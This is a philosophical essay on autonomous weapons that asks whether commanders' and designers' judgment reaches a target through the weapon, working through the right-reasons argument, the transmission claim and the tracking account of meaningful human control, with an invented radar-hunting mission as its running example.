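# Whether human judgment can be transmitted through an autonomous weapon to its targets

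## Who decides what when an autonomous weapon is used

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The US Department of Defense adopted a similar definition in 2012, and *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) takes it as a starting point. The definition covers weapons that a human supervisor can override as well as weapons that nobody can stop. States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN-backed treaty. In November 2026 they agreed to keep working towards a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few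 conflict zones, though not widely.

Some philosophers object to autonomous weapons, however rarely they err, because the weapons kill without moral judgment and without acting for the reasons that would justify a killing. The best-known version of this argument is in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015). The International Committee of the Red Cross raised a similar worry in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, written after a meeting of experts in August 2017, when it asked whether computer-controlled processes should be allowed to replace human decisions on the use of force. One reply is that commanders and designers still do the judging when they build the weapon and set its mission, and the weapon carries their reasons to the target. Assessing that reply requires knowing who decides what, when they decide it, and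 how much they know at the time.

### What sets an autonomous weapon apart

Suppose an air-defence radar is parked beside a farm track. An officer who has spotted it on a satellite image can enter its position into a guided missile. However sophisticated its guidance, the missile steers towards a radar that the officer chose. The crew of a remotely piloted drone can find the same radar on a video feed and fire while looking at it. With an autonomous weapon, someone specifies a kind of object and a place to search, and the weapon finds this particular radar without anyone having chosen it.

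The CCW's group of government experts drew much the same boundary. Its draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, including systems for which a human operator has set the parameters of the target. In September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair distinguished two cases. In the first, personnel themselves determine a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. In the second, they give the system a category of targets and leave it to determine which objects within the category to attack. The chair said the characterization covers systems of the second kind. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, as the chair told a later United Nations meeting.

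Military writers often classify weapons by the human's role in a "loop" of decisions. Dombrovszki takes the scheme from the lawyers William Marra and Sonia McNeil. An operator "in the loop" must carry out at least one step. A supervisor "on the loop" watches, and can veto, a system that can carry out every step alone. A human "out of the loop" has no veto. Dombrovszki's examples of on-the-loop systems are the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and the Harop, a loitering munition (a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target).

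Philosophers tend to have more complex weapons in mind. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, places autonomous weapons on a spectrum that runs from the antipersonnel mine, which "decides" to explode when its sensor registers pressure, to a machine with the mind of a moral agent. Sparrow's working definition adds to the usual one the requirement that the weapon be complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what it will attack and why, even when it functions perfectly. This condition is meant to exclude the Phalanx. Purves and colleagues also write mainly about weapons more advanced than today's, though they think their arguments apply to many weapons with less autonomy.

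### The radar mission

In an invented case, an army wants to fly aircraft through a region that the enemy defends with mobile radars. The radars guide anti-aircraft missiles, and each has a crew of three in a cabin beside the antenna. Intelligence officers know that some radars have moved into an area of 20 by 20 kilometres, mostly farmland. They do not know how many radars are there, or where, because the crews keep moving them.

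At noon a commander orders the launch of one loitering munition, which starts searching at once. For two hours it will attack any air-defence radar it detects in the area, except within a kilometre of a village whose coordinates the staff have entered. If it has found nothing by two o'clock, it will disarm itself and land in a field. At ten past one it detects a matching signal, dives, and destroys a radar and kills its crew.

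In this basic version, nobody watches through the munition's sensors, and nobody can stop or redirect it after activation. Armies have practical reasons to accept this. Remote control needs a data link, and Sparrow notes that an enemy can jam such links or attack the satellites that carry them. Combat, especially in the air, may also move too fast for a person to keep up.

Six steps lead to the death of the crew, and people take four of them.

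| Step | Who decides | What they know at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile and error thresholds | Engineers, years earlier | What the radar's signal looks like and how the software performs in trials. They do not know where or against whom anyone will use it. |
| Approval for service | Legal reviewers and procurement officials | Trial results and the uses the army has in mind. They do not know this mission. |
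| Mission parameters | The commander and staff, that morning | The military plan, the terrain, the village and recent intelligence. They do not know which radars are there. |
| Activation | The commander, at noon | The same, with the latest reports. |
| Match | No person; the software compares a signal with the profile | No person knows of the signal. |
| Strike | No person; it follows automatically from the match | People learn of it afterwards, if at all. |

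A target profile is the sensor description that an object must match before the weapon attacks it. For the radar mission, the profile describes the frequency, length and spacing of radio pulses. The munition's software measures each signal it receives and scores how closely the signal fits the profile. Engineers must choose the score at which the weapon attacks. A low threshold means the munition will sometimes attack a weather radar, while a higher one makes it miss more real air-defence radars, which may then shoot down aircraft. Choosing the threshold therefore means weighing civilian lives against pilots' lives, which is not a purely technical decision. The engineers, or the officials who write their specifications, make that decision long before anyone knows which civilians and pilots it will affect.

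The threshold also doesn't determine how dangerous a given mission is. If one civilian transmitter in 500 scores high enough to trigger an attack, and the errors are independent, a munition that passes all five civilian transmitters in an area of farmland will attack one by mistake on about one mission in a hundred. Along a busy coast with fifty, it will do so on slightly fewer than one in ten. Working out the risk therefore requires both the engineers' knowledge of the error rate and the commander's knowledge of the area. This supports the complaint in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that critics of these weapons treat reliability as a simple measure that anyone can easily derive.

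States next decide whether to approve the weapon. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges them to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) argues that states must not hand this duty to companies with money at stake. Much of this work happens during procurement. According to a notice from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, on the meetings page of the UN disarmament office, UNODA, this is when officials specify how people and machine will interact, conduct legal reviews and test whether the system does what its makers promise. The reviewers judge a type of weapon and its expected uses rather than any particular attack.

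Mission parameters are the limits people set before a mission, including target types, area, duration, and conditions for attacking or holding back. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* describes a design by the roboticist Ronald Arkin in which the rules loaded into the weapon include the coordinates of hospitals, schools and cultural monuments where it may not fire. At the September 2026 session, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that it does not read the agreed text as ruling out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorized beforehand. The group of governmental experts had already called for limits on target types, duration and scope in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023).

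Activation is the human act that starts the weapon's search. In the radar mission it coincides with the launch, but a crew could also launch a munition and switch on its search an hour later. Activation is also the last thing any person does in the mission. When the signal arrives at ten past one, the software scores it, checks that the source lies inside the area and outside the circle around the village, and sends the munition into its dive. Whether this counts as a decision is open to dispute, but no person had determined beforehand that the munition would strike this particular radar, with these three people in it.

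### The rules a strike has to satisfy

Just war theory is the ethics of when people may go to war and how they may fight, and much of the law of armed conflict follows it. Four of its terms matter here.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Military necessity allows only the force that a legitimate military aim requires, so wanton destruction is wrong even when no civilians are nearby. Nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight"), which means someone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

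A target profile can meet much of the requirement of distinction when the target is a radar, because few civilians own anything that emits the pulses of an air-defence system. Sparrow, who favours a ban, accepts that narrow roles of this kind greatly reduce the difficulty of telling legitimate from illegitimate targets. Proportionality is harder to build in. Sparrow points out that it depends on what the army gains by destroying the target, whether other means would work, and whether a second chance is likely. The commander has some of this information, but the radar's signal contains none of it.

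At least part of the law seems to expect human judgment to come before a strike. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, by ICRAC, a committee that campaigns for robot arms control, quotes a passage of Protocol I addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It requires them to refrain from launching an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm. People can judge what is likely before a weapon is launched.

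### The right-reasons argument

Purves and colleagues think something would still be wrong even if the munition complied with all these rules on every mission. They raise two objections. The first is that no set of rules can capture moral judgment, so a machine that runs on rules will make moral mistakes. In the second, the right-reasons argument, they grant for the sake of argument that the machine decides as well as a person would.

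It leans on the case of a sociopathic soldier. He joins a just war of defence because he likes following orders, kills only combatants, and respects distinction and proportionality throughout. He is no sadist. The fact that an act would harm someone simply does not count, for him, as a reason against doing it. If it is troubling to send this man to war, then it should be troubling to send a machine that is like him in the relevant respect. In numbered premises:

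1. Whoever or whatever decides that a person shall live or die in war ought to decide for the right reasons, meaning the considerations that would justify the killing.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain mental states: beliefs and desires on one account, and on another an attitude of taking some consideration to be a reason.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such mental states.
4. So autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons.
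5. When people use an autonomous weapon to kill, the weapon makes the decision about who lives and who dies.
6. So the use of autonomous weapons leaves decisions about life and death to something that cannot make them for the right reasons, and this is a strong moral reason against it.

The first premise has a long history. Just war theorists have always asked whether a state goes to war with the right intention. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins trace a similar concern with the individual soldier's will from Augustine to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. They also defend the third premise, arguing that beliefs and desires probably require some form of conscious experience.

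Purves and colleagues stop short of calling for a ban, because they think the reason against using autonomous weapons is always present but can be outweighed, for example if the weapons made far fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers do. In their landmine example, a mine that could pick out combatants would be open to their objection in a way that an ordinary mine is not, because it would choose its victims. It would still improve on the ordinary mine by sparing civilians. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues for using such weapons once they keep to the laws of war as well as crewed systems do, since fewer young people would then carry the psychological and moral burden of killing.

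Dombrovszki doubts that the argument's first premise applies to soldiers. In an army, responsibility runs up the chain of command, and it may be enough that commanders give their orders with the right intention. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom wrote the original paper, concede that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for cruel ones either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this point to defend the machines, arguing that real soldiers are likely but not certain to act well, so a weapon incapable of bad motives might be preferable. This is an incomplete answer to the original argument because it compares two defects without showing that the weapon's defect is harmless.

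*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) is a short reply published in *Res Publica*. Simpson calls the argument unsound in the abstract but does not identify the faulty premise there, so the abstract gives no reason to count Simpson among those who say that the weapon transmits its users' judgment.

Dombrovszki relaxes the demand on whoever does the killing. One can instead keep the demand in full and hold that people meet it, because people, not the weapon, make the decisions. The philosopher Michael Robillard defends this view of who decides. Nathan Wood comes close to it in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), holding that even unsupervised systems can extend the will of those who deploy them. Sparrow grants that the strongest form of the charge that autonomous weapons disrespect their victims works only if the robot itself does the killing.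 If the weapon is merely the means by which a commander kills, the charge has to rest on convention.

The transmission claim is that an autonomous weapon kills its targets on the basis of the judgment people exercise when they design and activate it. This is an objection to premise 5, that the weapon decides who lives and who dies.

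## The argument that the weapon carries its user's reasons

The munition in the radar mission stores a target profile, some coordinates and a time limit, none of which is a reason. When defenders of autonomous weapons say that the weapon carries people's reasons to the target, they must mean that the strike is connected in some way to what those people thought beforehand. That connection could take several forms, some much easier to establish than others.

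### Four things that can pass from a person to a target

A causal effect passes through a weapon when something a person does results in a death. An intention passes when the person meant to kill that target, or any target of that kind, and the death comes about as intended. Responsibility passes when others may fairly hold the person to account for the death. A judgment passes when the person has concluded that the killing is justified and the killing happens on the basis of that conclusion. The right-reasons argument concerns judgment, so Purves and colleagues would not be satisfied to learn that a commander caused the radar crew's deaths, intended them and will answer for them.

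Suppose a soldier fires at an enemy sentry, misses, and kills a farmer he could not see behind a hedge. The soldier caused the farmer's death but neither intended it nor judged it justified, and his blame depends on how well he checked what lay behind the sentry. If he had hit the sentry after judging him a legitimate target, then effect, intention, responsibility and judgment would all have passed to the target together. This is what usually happens with an aimed shot, so people seldom need to distinguish the four.

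Suppose a man posts a letter bomb to a former business partner out of spite, knowing that the partner does not deserve to die. The partner opens it three days later. Despite the delay, the sender caused the death, intended it and is fully to blame. As the American philosopher Donald Davidson remarks in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), when one person poisons another, the death may come long after the act that caused it. But no judgment that the killing was justified reached the partner, because the sender never made one. The bomb worked as planned, so even a perfectly reliable device can kill without any such judgment behind it.

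An order to a soldier is more complicated, because the soldier can think. Say a commander weighs the likely harm to civilians and orders a platoon to destroy a fuel depot. A sergeant who understands the purpose can apply the commander's reasoning to situations the order didn't cover, for example by calling off the attack if the depot turns out to be empty. Schieman, in *The Soldier’s Share*, describes how soldiers who lose contact with headquarters fall back on the "commander's intent", which includes the result the commander wants and the risks the commander will accept. He thinks it would be quite wrong to trust a simple autonomous weapon in this way. But another sergeant might burn the same depot because he fears a court martial and has never asked what it is for. The commander's intention and responsibility reach the depot through him just as well, but the reasoning behind the order stays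 with the commander.

Superiors can also be responsible for a killing that they never ordered or wanted. Schieman's main case is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her family. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman blames Green's superiors for leaving him on duty. They are to blame for failing to make a judgment about him that they should have made.

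### Getting the wanted result in the wrong way

Intention is harder to transmit through a weapon than the letter bomb suggests. Davidson held that people's beliefs and desires both cause their intentional actions and make sense of them. He also saw that this kind of causation is not enough to make something intentional. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* credits Daniel Bennett with an example in which a poor shot tries to kill a man and misses, but the noise startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman wanted the death and caused it, but he did not bring it about intentionally. Davidson's own example, which *On deviant causal chains* (2009) quotes, is a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on his rope. He knows that loosening his grip would do it, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens without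 his choosing to let go.

Philosophers call these deviant causal chains. Davidson wrote, "The causal chain must follow the right sort of route," but thought it hopeless to specify what the right sort was, and Keil defends this view. One proposal is that events follow the right route when they go as the agent planned. Keil objects that every course of events departs a little from the plan, and that plans leave most of the details open.

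The plan is still a fair guide to the radar mission. The commander planned for the munition to find a match and dive, but left open exactly where and when. In a different case, the munition wrongly scores a weather station's signal as a match and dives on it. An air-defence radar happens to be standing thirty metres away under some trees, switched off, and the explosion destroys it and kills its crew. The commander wanted to destroy such a radar, activated the munition to do so, and got the result. But the plan failed, and the commander was merely lucky, as the gunman was with the pigs.

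The commander probably cannot avoid the problem by intending something broader, such as the destruction of radars by whatever route the munition happens to take. Keil calls such intentions "stoic" and doubts that there are any. If an intention could cover every unforeseeable turn of events, there would be no difference between the things people do and the things that happen to them. A commander who says "I intend whatever the munition does" has accepted the consequences in advance, which is relevant to responsibility, but has not formed an intention about any of them.

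### The premises of the transmission claim

Different defenders of autonomous weapons supply different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Before activation, the people who design and activate the weapon judge that it is justified to attack a certain kind of target within certain limits.
2. The weapon makes no decision of its own. It is a tool, a thing through which people act.
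3. When the weapon works as these people expect, it strikes a target because the target falls under their judgment, and in the way they planned.
4. If a tool kills someone because the killing falls under people's judgment, and in the way they planned, then the killing takes place on the basis of that judgment.
5. So when an autonomous weapon works as expected, it kills on the basis of human judgment.

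**Premise 1** is plainly false of some users, since a commander may launch the munition out of habit or to use up old stock. It can hold only for people who have considered whether the attack is justified, and Susanne Burri has such people in mind in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2017). She argues that a targeting decision is not always morally flawed just because a machine made it. In a passage that Arandjelović quotes in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, she writes that the machines need not be sophisticated moral reasoners. It is enough that a conscientious commander "deploys them only in contexts where they are able to identify sufficient conditions" for permissible killing.

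The munition can identify a pattern of radio pulses, but this pattern is a *sufficient* condition for a justified killing only if everything else that the justification requires is already in place: the armies are fighting, the radars endanger aircraft that really are going to fly, and few civilians are nearby. Schieman makes a similar point about the Captor, a mine that the US Navy introduced in the late 1970s. It lay under water and released a homing torpedo when its sensors picked up the sound of a Soviet attack submarine. Sinking the submarine was justified only if there were also hostilities and a military need, and naval commanders had to settle those questions when they chose the time, place and manner of laying the mines.

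The transmission claim is most plausible when the commander makes a conditional judgment. At noon the commander concludes that destroying an air-defence radar and killing its crew is justified if the radar is in this area before two o'clock and outside the circle around the village. The only remaining question is whether such a radar is there, which the munition detects. Similarly, an investor can instruct a broker's computer to buy certain shares if the price falls to 40. If the computer buys them while the investor is at lunch, it would be odd to say that the computer judged them worth buying. The investor made that judgment, provided that the price was the only question still open.

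Burri's passage, however, answers the objection that no set of rules can capture morality. Arandjelović, who finds her restriction needlessly tight, says she replies differently to the right-reasons argument. Burri complains that its proponents never explain why missing reasons should matter in a machine that always chooses acceptably. She also rejects the comparison with the sociopathic soldier, since he behaves well only because a decent superior constrains him, whereas the machine is assumed to be faultless. And she grants that when a soldier on the just side faces very little risk, it is best for an enemy to be killed by a soldier who "feels the weight of the decision" and acts with empathy and for the right reasons. If the commander's judgment arrived intact through the machine, such a soldier would seem to add only empathy. Burri defends the weapons but only partly supports the transmission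 claim.

The best-known defence of **Premise 2**, that the weapon makes no decision of its own, is Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), which replies to Purves and colleagues. Robillard thinks they have imagined something incoherent, a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. He sets out the alternatives most plainly in a blog post, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*. Either the weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense or it is not. If it is, it can guide itself by moral reasons and is responsible for what it does. It may also have rights and interests, so people might wrong it by reprogramming it or sending it to war. If it is not an agent, responsibility falls on people, to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have acted otherwise. Robillard denies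 that there is a "weird moral chimera" in between, and so denies that there is a third kind of decision.

Robillard thinks that any realistic weapon is a social institution in physical form. An institution works by collective procedures, and he holds that it makes no moral difference whether software or an office of workers carries them out. Suppose the munition sent its readings to an office, where one clerk measured the pulses, another looked up the score in a table, a third checked the map, and a fourth pressed a button if every box on the form was ticked. Nobody would think the office had a will of its own. The clerks would only be applying rules set by the engineers and the commander, and a computer that applies the same rules is no more a decision-maker than the office.

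This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that the software must contain a new decision-maker. It also weakens the strongest form of Sparrow's charge of disrespect. But clerks can question what they are doing. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), locates human agency in the ability to refuse an order, and any of the four clerks could refuse. The comparison is exact only if the clerks never ask what the forms are for. An office that kills people without anyone in it considering whether they should die is a poor model of killing for the right reasons. If the office and the software are morally alike, the objection may apply to both.

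The dilemma itself also has some difficulties. Robillard writes that a machine with additional autonomy would bear responsibility in proportion to that autonomy, which suggests that agency comes in degrees rather than being simply present or absent. In a blog post republished by the Oxford Martin School, Leveringhaus calls such a robot an agent, because it responds to its surroundings and adjusts its behaviour, but not a moral agent, because it makes no sense to praise or blame it. Robillard can accept this description as long as he adds that adjusting one's behaviour is not the kind of deciding that premise 5 of the right-reasons argument is about, and this seems correct.

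The main difficulty remains even if one accepts the dilemma. The fact that the machine did not decide who would die does not imply that a person did, since perhaps nobody decided. Robillard admits that some harms are pure accidents and that an institution's output can fail to match the intentions of the individuals who contributed to it, which he attributes to the blind spots of collective action generally. Purves and colleagues could therefore reword their premise to say that using an autonomous weapon leaves people's lives to a process in which nobody decides about them, for the right reasons or any others. The dilemma does not answer that version, so defenders have to show that people's judgment governs the strike, which premises 3 and 4 are meant to do.

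Schieman also calls these weapons tools, "albeit a rather sophisticated one", but he does not consistently treat them as tools. He discusses Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, which the navy generally allows to fire automatically only in last-ditch defence, when people could not react in time. Even this policy, he writes, "entrusts the system with morally significant decisions". Tools do not make decisions. Something that makes its own decisions in carrying out an assigned task is a delegate, and a defender of premise 2 must deny that the weapon is one. Schieman also compares the most sophisticated weapons with teenagers, to whom the law gives limited permissions until their judgment matures. The comparison helps him show that adults can stay responsible for what they permit, but it does not support the transmission claim, because parents who lend a teenager the car do not transmit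 their judgment through the teenager.

**Premise 3** connects the strike with the earlier judgment. In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), Leveringhaus describes autonomous weapons as "executors of targeting decisions made by their human programmers". His later chapter gives the example of Tam, a programmer who instructs a weapon to find and kill enemy combatants. Tam decides that enemy combatants shall die, and the weapon makes only what Leveringhaus calls a "micro-choice", attacking one combatant rather than another. He compares this with firing a mortar shell towards enemy positions, which may kill any or none of the soldiers there. Often the only explanation for a particular death is that the man was a combatant standing in the wrong place. The Oxford Martin post adds that soldiers do not choose their own targets either, since the whole point of a military is that others choose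 for them.

Schieman's account of the American fire-bombing of Japan supports the comparison with soldiers. He holds General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the campaign, far more culpable than the bombardiers. He says individual soldiers are often in no position to weigh the killing they do against the aims of the war, and he wonders what difference robotic bombers would have made. If people well above the bombardier do the weighing, replacing the bombardier with a machine may remove less judgment than it seems to.

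Premise 3 looks true when the munition dives on a real air-defence radar, but it is false of the strike on the weather station, even when a hidden radar happens to be within reach of the blast. The words "when the weapon works as these people expect" therefore exclude many cases. Leveringhaus himself considers autonomous weapons too unpredictable for most of the places where armies have recently fought. He still holds their users responsible for unforeseen harm, because they deploy the weapon knowing that it may behave unexpectedly. This is responsibility for taking a risk, and it applies whether or not anybody judged the resulting death to be justified.

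Leveringhaus, the writer who did most to describe the weapon as an executor, also thinks something is lost when it replaces a soldier. A soldier may spare an enemy out of pity or mercy even when killing him would be permissible. An autonomous weapon with no human supervisor will carry out its programming, so nobody can revise the decision to kill when it takes effect. He admits that high-altitude bombing had already made such mercy less possible, and that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss.

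**Premise 4** is that a judgment becomes the basis of a killing when a tool carries it out as planned. Suppose the sociopathic soldier takes the munition's place, under a commander who weighs every attack with great care. If the commander's careful judgment were enough, it would also be the basis of the soldier's killings, and sending him to war would not be troubling. Defenders can answer that the soldier is an agent who decides for himself to kill, whereas the munition is a tool. This is a fair answer, since nobody worries that a rifle lacks compassion. But it makes premise 4 depend heavily on premise 2, and it doesn't explain what it takes for a killing to happen *because* it falls under somebody's judgment. It isn't enough for the judgment to be among the causes, since the commander's judgment was also among the causes of the strike on the weather station.

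### What it means for a weapon to track reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer the most exact account of the missing connection. They developed it for a slightly different purpose, which was to explain when people remain in control of an autonomous system.

The argument starts from a theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to this theory, people have the control over an action that responsibility requires if the mechanism that produces the action is their own and responds to reasons. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see an injured person in the street, know that he ought to help, and be unable to go out. His behaviour comes from his own mind but does not respond to the reasons he recognises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism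 through which people act, and ask whether the people and the machine together respond to reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to define "responds". For Nozick, a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. The belief then *tracks* the fact. They illustrate the failure of tracking with an image classifier that learned to sort photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolves stood in snow, and the software had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

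Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices lie between the people and the effects. The system's behaviour would differ accordingly if either the relevant facts or the people's reasons were different. The system need not be infallible, but people have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably it must respond.

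The condition explains what was wrong with the strike on the weather station. The munition would have dived even if no air-defence radar had been standing under the trees. It destroyed the right kind of object, but that object's presence made no difference to what it did. Davidson would doubt that any such test catches every deviant chain, but this test catches this one and gives "because" in premises 3 and 4 a checkable meaning.

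One can test whether the weapon carries its user's reasons by changing one fact about the radar mission and asking whether the munition's behaviour would change along with the commander's reasons.

| Suppose instead that | Do the commander's reasons still support the strike? | Does the munition still strike? |
|---|---|---|
| The signal comes from a weather radar | No | No, unless the software scores it wrongly |
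| The radar stands inside the circle around the village | No | No |
| The commander decides before noon to spare the eastern half of the area, where the radar stands | No | No, because the staff enter a smaller area |
| The enemy has no missiles left for the radar to guide | Probably not | Yes |
| Farm workers are sheltering beside the cabin | Perhaps not | Yes |

The munition tracks only the reasons that somebody turned into a measurement or a coordinate before activation. Other reasons affect the strike only through the commander's estimate, made at noon, that they were unlikely to matter in this area during these two hours. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. Choosing thinly populated farmland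 helps the munition in a similar way, but it is less secure than a separate lane because people can still enter the fields. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with critics that robots could not track what the laws of war require in open and changing surroundings, but they left open the possibility that future weapons could do so in suitably restricted operations.

The account gives the transmission claim limited support, because it does not specify whose reasons the system must track, so long as they are human, and does not require the reasons to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They conclude that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's wrongful reasons. In that sense, the letter bomb also tracked its sender's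 reasons. A weapon can therefore satisfy the condition even if none of the reasons it carries to the target would justify the killing.

Veluwenkamp (2022) finds the tracking condition ambiguous between two kinds of reason. A *motivating* reason is the belief and desire on which someone acts, while a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain, and it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition should concern normative reasons. He points out that drug addicts also act on motives, but lack the ability to respond to the facts that count against taking the drug.

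In the radar mission, the commander's motivating reason is the belief that aircraft will soon fly within range of the radars, together with the wish to protect the pilots. The normative reason, if that belief is true, is the fact that the aircraft will soon be in range. A munition that tracks the motivating reason acts on the commander's belief even if it is false. Tracking the normative reason is better for anyone near the target, because the munition then responds to the facts, but it need not transmit anyone's judgment. A weapon that could detect every morally relevant fact would pass the test even if the commander had activated it without thinking.

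The transmission claim requires that the commander has concluded that certain facts justify the killing, that those facts really do justify it, and that the munition strikes because they hold. Veluwenkamp describes the same match between motive and justification within one person, who acts for a good reason when what motivates them is a fact that does count in favour of the action. Dividing this match between a person and a machine is demanding but coherent. The investor and the broker's computer achieve it whenever the price really is all that matters.

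### Whether judgment passes, or only responsibility

Robillard and Schieman mainly address the worry that nobody could fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does, and on that point they are largely convincing. But people are often responsible for things that their judgment did not guide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who deal with responsibility under a separate "tracing" condition, mention the driver who causes an accident while too drunk to control his actions. His responsibility traces back to his decision to drink, knowing that he would drive, even though his judgment was not guiding the car when the accident happened. Veluwenkamp would separate responsibility from guidance by judgment completely, so that tracing alone settles who is responsible.

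The law of command that Schieman relies on works in the same way. After the Second World War the Allies executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities in the Philippines, and the standard named after him holds commanders responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew. Suppose the commander of the radar mission never reads the report on civilian transmitters, and the munition kills a meteorologist. The commander is to blame for failing to make a judgment, so the blame doesn't show that the commander's judgment reached the meteorologist. Even if someone proved that a person is always responsible for an autonomous weapon's killings, that would not refute the right-reasons argument.

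The commander caused the deaths of the three people in the radar cabin, and because the munition worked as planned, the intention to kill the crew of any radar it found applied to them too. The commander knew what sort of weapon it was and where it would search, and can fairly be asked to answer for the result. But whether the crew died on the basis of the commander's *judgment* depends on whether the presence of a working air-defence radar, in that area and during those two hours, was enough to justify killing them. If it was, and the commander had good grounds for thinking so, the only open question was whether such a radar was there. The munition settled that by detecting one, so the judgment was transmitted. If the justification also depended on something the munition could not detect, the commander took a chance on it and is responsible for doing so.

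## The objection that the weapon's own selection breaks the link

If two radars had been transmitting at ten past one, the munition would have attacked one of them, and no person would have picked which. In an interview with Ethics & International Affairs, Sparrow said that writers disagree about what "choosing the targets" means here, but that in some sense the system itself determines who should live or die. If so, the commander's judgment may never reach the radar crew, because the weapon's own selection comes between them.

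### More than a tool, less than a moral agent

People often break the connection between someone else's act and its result. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife contributes to the stabbing a customer later commits with it, but nobody would say that the shopkeeper stabbed the victim by means of the customer. Courts often reason similarly when one person's free and informed act comes between another person's conduct and the harm. A rifle cannot break the connection between the soldier who fires it and the resulting death. An autonomous weapon is not a free and informed person either, so if it breaks the connection, it must do so through some capacity short of full agency.

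Robillard denies that anything lies between a responsible agent and a mere device, but Sparrow thinks a machine that falls short of moral agency could still be an "artificial agent", or resemble one closely enough to cast doubt on whether it transmits its user's intention. He has in mind weapons whose behaviour people would struggle to explain without adopting an "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. For example, hardly anyone could work out a chess program's next move from its code, but a good player can often guess it by assuming that the program wants to save its queen. Sparrow's clearest examples are weapons whose behaviour comes largely from machine learning, or from genetic algorithms, which produce software by varying and selecting it over many generations.

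A chess player who secretly copies every move from a phone program at a tournament wants to win, plays the moves and is to blame for cheating. But the judgment that the knight belongs in the centre is not the player's, even though the program is not a moral agent and isn't accountable to anyone. A device can therefore settle a question that its user never settled. That is enough to threaten the transmission claim, even if the program doesn't "really" decide where the knight goes. The objection doesn't require a half-responsible machine of the kind Robillard finds incoherent.

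Chess software need not displace its user in this way. Suppose a player has already decided to move the queen whenever it is attacked, and the phone only buzzes when that happens. The player is still acting on their own judgment. The munition in the radar mission is like the phone, provided the commander has already decided what should happen if an air-defence radar is there.

A more capable weapon would be like the program that supplies the moves. Engineers might train such a weapon, a *planning munition*, on thousands of simulated missions. The commander would order it to protect the aircraft crossing the area that afternoon and to keep harm to civilians proportionate. It would then determine which radars matter most, whether to wait for a better target, and whether too many farm workers are standing near a cabin. Nobody would have decided these things beforehand, and perhaps nobody could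 explain its answers afterwards.

### Sparrow's two answers

Advocates of autonomous weapons tend to praise them for abilities like those of the planning munition. Sparrow observes that this praise is in tension with the claim that the weapons are only tools. The more people admire a weapon's ability to make complex decisions without an operator, the harder it is to believe that it directly connects the killer with the person killed.

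The strength of the objection depends largely on which abilities the weapon's supporters admire. Sparrow reports that Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than soldiers, combine information faster, feel no fear or anger, and be able to take greater risks to make sure of a target. Most of this could describe an excellent tool, since binoculars improve on the eye and a missile feels no anger. The claim that a robot will apply the ethics of war better than people do is different, because someone who says that the weapon will judge proportionality better than the commander cannot also say that it merely carries out what the commander decided.

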